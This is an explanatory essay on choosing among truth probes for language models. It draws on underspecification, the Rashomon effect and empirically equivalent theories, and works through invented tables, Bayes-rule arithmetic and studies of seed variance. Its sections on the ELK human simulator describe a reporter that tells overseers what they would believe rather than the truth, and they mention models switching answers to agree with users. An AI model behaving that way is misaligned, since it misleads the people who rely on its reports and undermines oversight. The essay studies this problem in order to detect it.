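# Underspecification and Empirically Equivalent Theories as Precedents for Choosing Among Truth Probes

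## Two probes that agree on every answer people can check

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a truth probe is a small classifier that uses the network's internal state to judge whether a statement is true. Researchers build such probes because a model's written answers are unreliable. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that training a model to imitate people can reproduce their errors, and that training it to please human raters can produce errors the raters fail to detect. A probe might avoid both problems if it tracks whether statements are true.

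Two probes can give the same answer to every question people can settle and still track different things. The table below gives an invented example. The truth feature is a quantity in the model's internal state that tracks whether a statement is true, as accurately as the model's information allows. The human-belief feature tracks what well-informed people would believe about the statement.

| Statement | Can people check it? | Truth feature | Human-belief feature |
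|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | Yes | true | true |
| 22 + 59 = 237. | Yes | false | false |
| Water boils at 100°C at sea level. | Yes | true | true |
| The Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes | false | false |
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | true | true |
| Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. | Yes | false | false |
| This program of two million lines contains a hidden backdoor. | No | true | false |
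| This new drug is harmless over thirty years of daily use. | No | false | true |

In the last two rows, the reviewers found no backdoor and the drug passed its trials, so informed people would believe the program clean and the drug safe. The model, whose training covered far more code and chemistry than any reviewer has read, detects signs that they missed. The mirror row is included because a feature that tracked popular superstition would get it wrong, and anyone with a list of correct answers would notice. The human-belief feature makes no such mistakes, so it is hard to detect.

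### Building and scoring a probe

As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model that several of the studies below use, each list has 8,192 entries. A linear probe multiplies every entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

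p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, b the constant and σ the S-shaped logistic function. Geometrically, θ is a direction in activation space, and a statement scores high if its activations lie far along that direction.

Finding a probe's weights usually takes trusted labels, meaning verdicts that people have established well enough to rely on. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fitted their probes to the activations at the last token of 800 true and 800 false statements. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 1,600 labels by accident, so researchers hold out some examples and score the probe on those. Because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, a good score on them is evidence about how the probe handles similar statements, but tells us little about how it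 handles other kinds.

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The six checkable statements in the table make nine pairs of one true and one false statement. Both features order all nine correctly, so both score 1. Nobody can compute the AUROC over all eight statements, because people can't check the ones about the backdoor and the drug. If the truth feature is also right about those two, the human-belief feature's AUROC over all eight is only 0.75, counting ties as half.

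Real probes do well by this measure. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction, fitted once on Qwen3-32B and then frozen, reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. But at a threshold that accepted only 1% of the false statements, the direction identified half of the true ones in the median model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that such directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and become unreliable when the verdict depends on intermediate calculations.

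### Why a model might carry both features

The human-belief feature helps predict text, since people mostly write what they believe. Less often, text also depends on what is true. A newspaper's report of an election result depends on the votes, even if they surprised the pundits, and a program's printed output depends on what the code does, even if its author intended something else. Representing the facts themselves would help a model predict this kind of text.

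*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way training could produce a truth feature. It starts from the observation that falsehoods cluster. In a corpus of news articles whose annotators had marked how certain each event was, about 2.1% of the clear-cut mentions were false. If falsehoods fell at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about double. Since one falsehood on a page makes another more likely, a model that detects the first can better predict the rest of the page.

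To measure the gain, they built a miniature world. Each training example joins two subjects to two attributes, such as France's capital to Paris and Churchill's nationality to British. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random. A model that can tell from the first pair which sort of example it is reading will predict the second attribute better. With a very large stock of attributes, the saving is the entropy of ρ:

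−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

Learning whether an example is true gives, on average, one bit of information when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks trained on these examples first memorised the pairs and then, more slowly, developed a direction separating true from false.

In the miniature world, "true" means the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in the training data. In real text, the most frequent answer to a factual question is usually the one informed people believe. The same pressure would therefore explain a human-belief feature just as well, so the result gives no reason to think that a probe fitted to ordinary facts has found anything more than human belief.

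There is better evidence that a model can represent a group's beliefs separately from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues collected two sets of statements that are false by present knowledge. The first contained claims that a historical figure would have accepted, such as Darwin on the aether that supposedly carries light waves, and the second contained claims on similar topics that the same figure would have rejected. A linear probe distinguished the sets with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). The truth probe scored both sets low, at −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are true now.

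Some of the 95.2% may reflect plausibility, since errors that clever people once believed tend to sound more convincing than errors nobody believed. Even taken at face value, the experiment separates truth from past belief but not from present belief, because its labels for "true" follow today's consensus. A probe for what well-informed people believe in 2026 would have passed all of these tests.

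### Burns's short list of candidates

Collin Burns, the 2022 paper's first author, saw this problem at the time. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a truth-like direction without labels, and in tests it classified statements correctly more often than the models' own answers did. Burns conceded that the paper did not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, in existing models or future ones. He guessed that the models of 2022 had little beyond a feature for what a human would say. He expected a model well past human level to also have a feature for its own beliefs, and he offered four hypotheses about how choosing between the two might then become manageable.

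Hypothesis 1 is that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. For a random question, representing whether a claim is true and whether people would think so helps the model predict text. Whether Bill Gates would think so is rarely useful to represent unless the prompt mentions him.

Hypothesis 2 is that people can find and enumerate these features. They would search for one that obeys basic logic (a statement and its negation should get opposite verdicts), then for another that also does so but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. But the two features are perfectly correlated on the six checkable statements in the table, so the search would miss one of them unless it included statements like the last two.

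Hypothesis 3 is that truth is on the list. Burns reasoned that a strong model shown correct answers to questions beyond human ability should continue with more correct answers. To do so, he argued, it would have to represent that the text so far was correct. He estimated a roughly 75 to 80 percent chance that models would represent truth this way. Most of that estimate depended on developers being able to bring this about, by prompting or by adjusting the training, if it did not happen by itself.

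If these three hypotheses hold, someone still has to pick from the list, and Burns measured the information this takes in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, three bits among eight, and ten among 1,024. He expected one to three bits to remain and thought that even ten would make little difference. Hypothesis 4 is that people can supply those bits without labels, for instance by using the confidence of each feature's outputs on questions that people cannot answer.

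Hypothesis 1 now looks weaker than it did. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes scored above 0.95 within each type and generalized well from one type to another. Their scores fell to about 0.55 when a model had switched its answer to agree with a user, and were no better when the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, which made true statements the unexpected ones. But a probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains truth directions with many degrees of generality. Models that can play hundreds of characters may have many more such features, one for each worldview.

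Choosing among several hundred candidates would still take fewer than ten bits, so the number of candidates alone does not rule out the proposal. But those bits are easy to get only with evidence that distinguishes the candidates. The six labels in the table give no evidence about which of the two features is which, and sixty thousand more like them wouldn't either.

### The human simulator

The rival predates Burns's proposal and comes from the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human direction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and people approve the plans whose forecast looks good. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering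 with the camera. To catch these, the people train another component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms. The human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone. The two give the same answers on the training scenes, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after a public contest for solutions, describes two worlds that produce the same video. The diamond is safe in the first, but in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human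 simulator outputs "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator outputs "yes" only in the first.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mark a doctored scene as safe, the simulator reproduces their mistake and ends with a lower loss than the direct translator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, concludes that a wrong label favours saying what the questioner thinks is true over telling the truth, and that the two rules do equally well when every label is correct. Likewise, in the table, an error that informed people share would count in favour of the human-belief feature.

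A linear probe is less powerful than the reporter in this story, which helps a little. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would survive the worst case, so they allowed for a reporter that carries out a human's reasoning itself. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can track human belief only if the model has already computed that belief and represented it along a direction. But human belief is far more useful for predicting human writing than for forecasting camera footage. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the same pair of reporters, and describes training a model under many levels of human oversight in the hope of drawing out what an ideal evaluator would accept.

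### The choice

Anyone choosing a truth probe is therefore likely to have trusted labels for easy statements and several candidates with near-perfect scores, but no labels for the statements that made a probe worth building. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recreated much of this position in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones. They list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient than truth, meaning that these features stand out more in the activations and are easier for a method to find. None of the techniques they tried was reliable. Their experiments used stand-ins for human beliefs, such as political leaning or a character's agreement with an answer. They could tell when a technique had failed because they had the right answers to the hard examples, but nobody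 has the right answers for the backdoor or the drug.

The question is what could justify choosing one of several tied probes when there are few trusted labels. Machine-learning researchers call a version of this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Philosophers of science call another version underdetermination, in which the evidence does not settle which theory to believe. The hardest cases are empirically equivalent theories, which make the same predictions about everything observable.

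## Deciding whether more labels could settle the choice

When two models tie, the usual remedy is to collect more labels and see which is more accurate. This can work for two truth probes only if they sometimes disagree about questions that people can check. If they disagree on even one in a thousand such questions, labels will eventually separate them.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Let T(x) be the truth value of a statement x, and let B(x) be what well-informed people would believe about it. Let C be the set of checkable statements. We assume that T(x) = B(x) for every x in C. Suppose someone has two probes, f₁ and f₂, and knows that one reproduces T and the other reproduces B, but not which is which.

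People now label n statements from C. To work out what the labels reveal, it helps to borrow a model from Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, who study how to pick the best of many ready-made classifiers with few labels. They assume that the best candidate matches each label with probability 1 − ε and misses it with probability ε. Each new label then multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε if the candidate predicted it and by ε if not, before rescaling. For two candidates that match k₁ and k₂ of the labels, this gives:

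posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − ε) / ε)^(k₁ − k₂)

On C the two probes always give the same verdict, so k₁ = k₂. The exponent is therefore zero, and the likelihood ratio, the factor that multiplies the prior odds, is 1. Someone who starts out 70% confident that f₁ is the truth probe should still be 70% confident after any number of labels. The same is true for any value of ε, and for any model of labelling in which a label's probability depends only on the probe's verdict.

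The labels can eliminate other candidates. If ε is 0.1, each statement like the one about the broken mirror divides by nine the odds that a probe tracks popular superstition rather than truth or informed belief. Enough labels can make it nearly certain that a probe tracks one of those last two, but they can't change the odds between them.

Those odds have to come from somewhere else. An early essay, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives its author's impression that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected sufficiently capable models to generalize by honestly reporting what they know. That expectation is a prior in the formula above, and it may be reasonable, but a high score on checkable questions doesn't support it.

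Probes output probabilities, so two probes with identical verdicts can still differ in confidence and therefore in loss, but this difference rarely helps to choose between them. Doubling all of a probe's weights and its constant makes it more confident without changing any verdict or what the probe tracks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't separate true from false at that point. To use differences in confidence as evidence, one would need to know how confident a truth probe should be in a given statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France."

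### The same result in bits

If two equally likely candidates disagree about a statement, a label that is certain to be right supplies the one bit needed to choose between them, and a label with a 10% error rate supplies about 0.53 bits. If they agree, labels supply no bits, however many are collected. Truth and informed belief agree on the statements in C, so labels from C cannot supply the bit needed to separate them, even if only a few bits are needed to choose from Burns's short list.

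Methods for choosing among classifiers already use this. Okanovic and colleagues propose estimating how much information the label of each example in an unlabelled pool would give about which candidate is best, then having a human label the most informative one. In tests on more than 1,500 classifiers and 16 datasets, this cut the number of labels needed to find the best classifier by up to 94% compared with the strongest competing method. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) also uses agreement and disagreement among the candidates to decide what to label. On 26 benchmark tasks, its method cut the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

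Such a method would find nothing in C worth labelling to choose between f₁ and f₂. If the pool also contained hard statements, it would select the ones about the backdoor and the thirty-year drug. These are the right statements to label, but nobody can supply the labels.

### What an ordinary tie looks like

Most ties between probes are easier to break. Suppose two probes disagree on 5% of checkable questions. Each statement is either true or false, so exactly one probe is right whenever they disagree. If the probes were equally good, each would be right in half of these cases on average, and the chance that a particular probe would be right in five out of five is 1/32, or about 0.03 (a one-sided sign test). Many researchers would accept five out of five as reasonable evidence that this probe is better on questions of this kind.

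The number of labels this takes depends on how rare the disagreements are:

| Share of checkable questions on which the probes disagree | Random labels needed, on average, to find five disagreements |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100 |
| 1% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 |
| 0% | no number suffices |

These figures are minimums because they assume that one probe is right in every disagreement. If it is right in only three quarters of them, reaching a similar significance level (0.04) takes about 16 disagreements, 12 of them in its favor. That requires 320 labels in the top row and 16,000 in the third.

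Most of those labels would be wasted on statements where the probes agree. Running a probe requires no labels, so someone can run both on 5,000 unlabelled statements and ask people to check only the five or so on which they differ. Even very rare disagreements can therefore be used with few labels, as long as they fall within C.

Showing that two probes belong in the bottom row is harder. If the probes agree on n randomly chosen statements, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 statements without a disagreement, the rate could therefore still be 0.1%, and labels would still work at that rate. Sampling alone can't show that the rate is exactly zero. Showing that requires a reason to expect the probes to agree throughout C, such as the premise that T = B there.

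### Three sources of ties

Statisticians have a name for the existence of many equally good models: the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of one crime. The models in question form the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class F whose loss on a dataset D is within a tolerance τ of the lowest achievable loss L*:

R = {f in F : L(f, D) ≤ L* + τ}

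Such sets can be large. For one well-known dataset on criminal reoffending, more than 1,000 small decision trees come within 1% of the best performance, and they use substantially different variables. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026), the source of this example, sorts the causes of the effect into three groups. Anyone thinking of buying labels needs to know how more data affects each group.

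*Statistical* sources are small samples and noise. Their effects shrink as the sample grows and vanish with unlimited data. *Structural* sources lie in the problem itself. Either the loss has several equally low points, or the data leave out something that would distinguish the models. More data of the same type does not remove these sources. *Procedural* sources are choices the model builder makes, such as where the optimiser starts and which models it may consider. A better algorithm or a wider class of models could in principle remove them.

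Someone choosing a probe will meet all three kinds of ambiguity. With 8,192 weights and 1,600 labels, many different directions fit the training data perfectly, but this statistical ambiguity shrinks as labels are added. The choice of layer and of how heavily to penalise large weights is procedural. The tie between truth and informed belief is structural. It arises because the data don't include the value of T outside C, not because of the shape of the loss, which has only one minimum for a standard linear probe with a penalty on large weights. According to Parikh, missing data of this kind can make models exactly equivalent on everything observed, a condition that econometricians study as partial identification.

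A simple causal example has the same form. Suppose either that X influences Y, which influences Z, or that Y influences both X and Z. Both arrangements can produce the same correlations among the three variables in a sample of any size, so a larger survey would not show which is correct. An experiment that changed X would, because Z would respond only in the first arrangement.

Parikh's remedies for structural ties are therefore different data or extra assumptions, which the available data can't test. Sometimes getting different data only requires waiting. For example, epidemic models that fit the first weeks of an outbreak equally well may no longer fit the data equally well once the outbreak peaks, but for the drug in the table the wait would be thirty years.

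A tie between probes is also worth breaking only if the choice between them matters. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on multiplicity, defines two models as exhibiting it if they perform about equally well on every chosen measure but differ by more than some threshold on another measure that matters. For probes, the measure of performance could be accuracy on C, and the other measure could be the share of hard statements that the two probes classify differently. Computing that share requires no labels, so researchers can learn that the choice matters before they know which probe is right.

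### One probe with two meanings

The cases so far involve two probes that disagree on some inputs. But a researcher who trains a probe in the usual way ends up with only one, and has to decide whether its score measures truth or informed belief. This needs different checks from choosing between two probes, although people often treat them as the same problem.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a game where a language model should answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. On the ally examples, the true answer is always the answer the task prescribes, so training a truth probe on them is the same computation as training a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu notes that identical labels do not imply that the activations contain two separate directions. Training can still have a single best solution, but the labels don't determine what that solution measures.

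The solution may well be a blend. Suppose the truth feature and the human-belief feature lie along perpendicular directions in the activations, with strengths s₁ and s₂. Let t and b be +1 when the respective feature gives the verdict "true" and −1 when it gives "false". A probe that puts weight u on one direction and v on the other produces the score:

u·s₁·t + v·s₂·b

On C, t equals b, so only the total u·s₁ + v·s₂ affects the score, and every blend with the same total fits the labels equally well. The usual penalty on large weights then selects the blend with the smallest sum of squared weights, which makes u and v proportional to s₁ and s₂. On a statement where the features disagree, its score is proportional to (s₁² − s₂²)·t. If the features are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe gives no verdict about the backdoor. If the human-belief feature is twice as strong, the probe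 gives the human verdict, with a score 60% of its usual size. More labels from C don't change the proportions of the blend, so in this simple case the probe's behavior on hard statements depends on the features' salience, which the labels don't affect.

A common check is to retrain the probe on different samples of checkable statements and see whether its verdicts on hard statements change. Stable verdicts are evidence against a statistical tie, but they therefore don't show whether the probe tracks truth or human belief, since a probe for either could be stable.

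Research on explaining how networks compute has the same two problems. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both"). The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might carry out the computation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, much as several probes can tie. The researchers could also assign different logic gates to the neurons in a single circuit and still match all the activations, which is closer to one probe having two meanings.

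Some ties of this kind are harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found non-unique circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and these circuits differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Two probes with different weights might likewise give the same answers on all the hard statements. It would then make no difference which one is used, though both could still be tracking human belief rather than truth.

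### Do truth and informed belief really coincide on C?

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if T = B throughout C, and that depends on whose beliefs B describes.

If B is what informed people believe offhand, the premise is false. People can check that 7,919 × 6,841 = 54,173,879, but hardly anyone has an opinion before doing the multiplication. If B is what experts believed at some date, the premise is also false wherever later work corrected them, as with the historical errors that Sturgeon and colleagues collected. Labels can count against both of these rivals, but not against a feature that tracks what people would conclude after checking a statement with every method available, because those methods settle every checkable question by definition. Similarly, in their vault example, Christiano and colleagues use the name "human simulator" even for a reporter that reasons as well as possible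 within the best model of the world that people can understand.

More labels, especially on questions that people could check but haven't, can therefore rule out the weaker versions of the human-belief feature, but not the strongest. How much this helps depends on which versions language models represent, and nobody has shown which they do. Training on human text would more obviously produce a feature for offhand or published opinion than the strongest version. If models represent such an opinion feature, labels on those unchecked questions are more useful than the formal argument suggests.

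The premise can also fail in a way that favours the wrong probe. The truth feature tracks truth only where the model represents the facts correctly, while the labels rest on what people know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example of the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. A map shows that the statement is false, but not how the model classifies it. If a model misrepresents a fact but correctly represents what people think about it, the two features disagree within C, and an accurate label favours the human-belief feature. Labelling errors would also favour that feature, as they do in the vault example. The probe that wins the sign test on checkable questions may therefore be the worse one for questions that people can't check.

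Other rivals are easier to separate from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Some checkable truths are surprising and some falsehoods sound natural, so ordinary labels are enough to distinguish these properties from truth if the labeled set includes such statements.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Run all the candidate probes on a large pool of unlabelled statements that people could check, and pick out those on which the verdicts differ. Include surprising truths and questions that nobody has yet looked up.
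2. If there are disagreements, label them with unusual care, and find out why the losing probe lost. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding the few data points that would tip training toward the human simulator, then relabelling them or throwing them out.
3. If there are no disagreements, ask whether there is a reason for that. Without one, a larger pool may still turn some up. If the rival is defined by what people would conclude after checking, stop paying for labels of this kind.
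4. Run the candidates on the hard statements as well. If they disagree there, the choice matters and has to rest on something other than ordinary labels. If they agree, any of them will do equally well or equally badly.
5. If there is only one probe, write down every other property that would have produced the same training labels. As long as informed belief is on that list, a perfect score on held-out checkable statements leaves the probe's meaning open.

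## Equally accurate models that behave differently elsewhere

Engineers often train the same model several times, get the same score on held-out data each time, and then see the copies behave differently on new data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this a research topic in its own right in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), which had circulated since 2020.

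*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) uses the word "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a predictor. It describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. Someone who trains a truth probe wants it to track truth, but the training only enforces agreement with the labels. Underspecification is a property of the whole pipeline, so nobody can detect it from a single model's score.

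### Two forecasts from the same early cases

One of the paper's examples involves no neural network at all. It uses the standard model of an epidemic, which divides N people into S who are still susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β · S · I/N

dI/dt = β · S · I/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes:

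dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference, but many combinations of β and D produce the same one. Here are two:

| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| D | 7 days | 28 days |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 3/28 per day | 3/28 per day |
| Early doubling time | 6.5 days | 6.5 days |
| Reproduction number, β · D | 1.75 | 4 |
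| Share of people infected at the peak | 11% | 40% |

The reproduction number, R₀ = β · D, is how many people one case infects while everyone else is susceptible. Infections peak when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of people infected at that moment:

1 − (1 + ln R₀) / R₀

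If a health service planned for the short infection but faced the long one, it would have about a quarter of the beds it needed. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the optimiser's starting value of D.

The early counts contain a little information about which forecast is right, because growth slows faster in the short-infection case as susceptible people become scarcer. When 1% of people have caught the disease, the two growth rates differ by about 1%, which is hard to see in noisy counts. When 5% have caught it, the rates differ by nearly 6%. The two epidemics are therefore like a pair of probes that disagree, but very rarely. A clinic could also tell the two apart in the first weeks by measuring how long patients stay infectious. This determines D directly, whereas early case counts only restrict a combination of D and β.

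### Changing only the random seed

To see how common such ties are in practice, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a predictor behaves outside its training distribution. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so if a behaviour changes a lot with the seed, the training pipeline does not control it. They found substantial variation of this kind in every domain they tried.

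Some of the stress tests were *stratified*, meaning they measured accuracy separately for different groups within the test data. For models that recognise skin conditions in photographs, the groups were patients with different skin types. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within the groups varied more.

Other tests were *shifted*. These use data from a new source, or altered data, to create a distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it is later used on). Models that detect eye disease were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and their performance varied more than standard validation suggested. In another test, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, had an accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Their accuracy on pixelated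 photographs varied over twenty times as much. A copy's result on one type of corruption was also a poor guide to its result on another, so a single stress test could not have identified a generally robust copy. Classifiers that started from a much larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the seed for the final stage of training changed.

*Contrastive* tests change one detail of an input and record how the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues applied them to models built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They measured how strongly each model's outputs for men and women in various occupations correlated with the actual share of women in those occupations. Among models with similar accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Anyone who chose one of these models for its accuracy would have left its reliance on gender to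 chance.

Arbitrary choices other than the seed can also be varied. People inherit many genetic variants in clusters, so within one population almost any variant in a cluster can stand in for the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic risk scores from British data, each with a different selection of stand-ins, and tested them on British and non-British people. The correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the same in both. A variant may predict well in Britain because it usually accompanies the variant that affects risk, but the two may not occur together as often in a population with a different ancestry. Similarly, a truth probe could rely on informed belief, which may match truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

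Ordinary test scores also move a little when the seed changes, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) suggests that this movement is mostly noise. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times. On a test set of 10,000 images, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, but the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the runs' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Under distribution shift, the differences between runs were large and genuine. These findings sharpen the contrast that D'Amour and colleagues reported. They also mean that retraining a model many times and keeping the copy with the best held-out score would usually gain almost nothing.

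### A hundred copies of BERT

The most detailed study of what such copies have learned is an older paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier differed between runs. On the standard evaluation set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

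A model can do well on that set by following a crude rule that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. McCoy and colleagues therefore used another set in which the rule often fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Nearly all copies did well on pairs where the rule gives the right answer, so a stress test made only of those pairs would have missed the problem.

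The copies also differed on the standard set. Pairs of copies agreed, on average, on 93.1% of its 9,815 examples, which leaves nearly 700 disagreements. For two probes, such disagreements seemed the best examples to label. Here the examples were already labeled, and the labels didn't help, because two copies with almost equal accuracy are each right about equally often when they disagree. Candidates can therefore tie in accuracy even when they often disagree on checkable questions, and breaking the tie requires looking at which kinds of question each one gets wrong.

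There is also evidence that the copies reached their answers in different ways. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group as using syntax and another as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. It also reports that Juneja and colleagues tested whether one copy's weights could be gradually changed into another's while the training loss stayed low, and that this sorted the copies into essentially the same two groups as the stress test had. So we can sometimes tell, without labels for the hard cases, that equally accurate models work differently. But the split alone doesn't show which group is using syntax.

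McCoy and colleagues think that small accidents determine which of many equally attractive end points training reaches. They suggest using either models with stronger built-in preferences or training data that covers more linguistic phenomena, so that fewer crude solutions would fit. Adding sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects is easy, but the equivalent for truth probes would require labels for statements like the one about the backdoor.

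### Does the problem go away in larger models?

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by present standards, and the evidence on larger models is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable, and the only two outlier runs had visible disturbances during training. Measures of gender bias varied a lot, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. However, runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

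Larger models may differ less between random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that predictions from different seeds diverge during training and then slowly reconverge. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when every run used the same data in the same order. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable across these runs.

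The closest recent match to D'Amour and colleagues' protocol is a speech recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used six different seeds to adapt a speech model containing a 2-billion-parameter language model. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. With an 8-billion-parameter language model and three seeds, the gaps were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The smaller gap on Common Voice doesn't show that the larger model helped, since three runs usually span a narrower range than six.

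They also checked whether an unreliable benchmark could explain the variation. They enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the sampling uncertainty nine times smaller. The spread between seeds hardly changed, so a shortage of test examples could not have been its main cause.

When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, the model's disparities between groups of speakers varied more from seed to seed. Increasing it to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety.

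*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses much smaller models but investigates the cause further. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements gave no coordinates, so the networks had to learn some kind of map from them. Yang and Park then trained each network to compute angles between lines connecting cities, using groups of cities that lay either all in the Americas or all outside them. On groups that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the pretraining losses had all been within 5% of each other. Accuracy on unmixed groups was not a good predictor either, since networks that failed on mixed groups did as well on unmixed ones as those that succeeded. The median accuracy on unmixed groups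 was 0.89.

Only 15 of the 278 networks scored 0.30 or more on mixed groups. Picking networks by lowest pretraining loss would not have helped much, since the 27 with the lowest loss included only two of the 15. A linear probe of the pretrained networks' activations was more useful, since its top-ranked tenth included seven.

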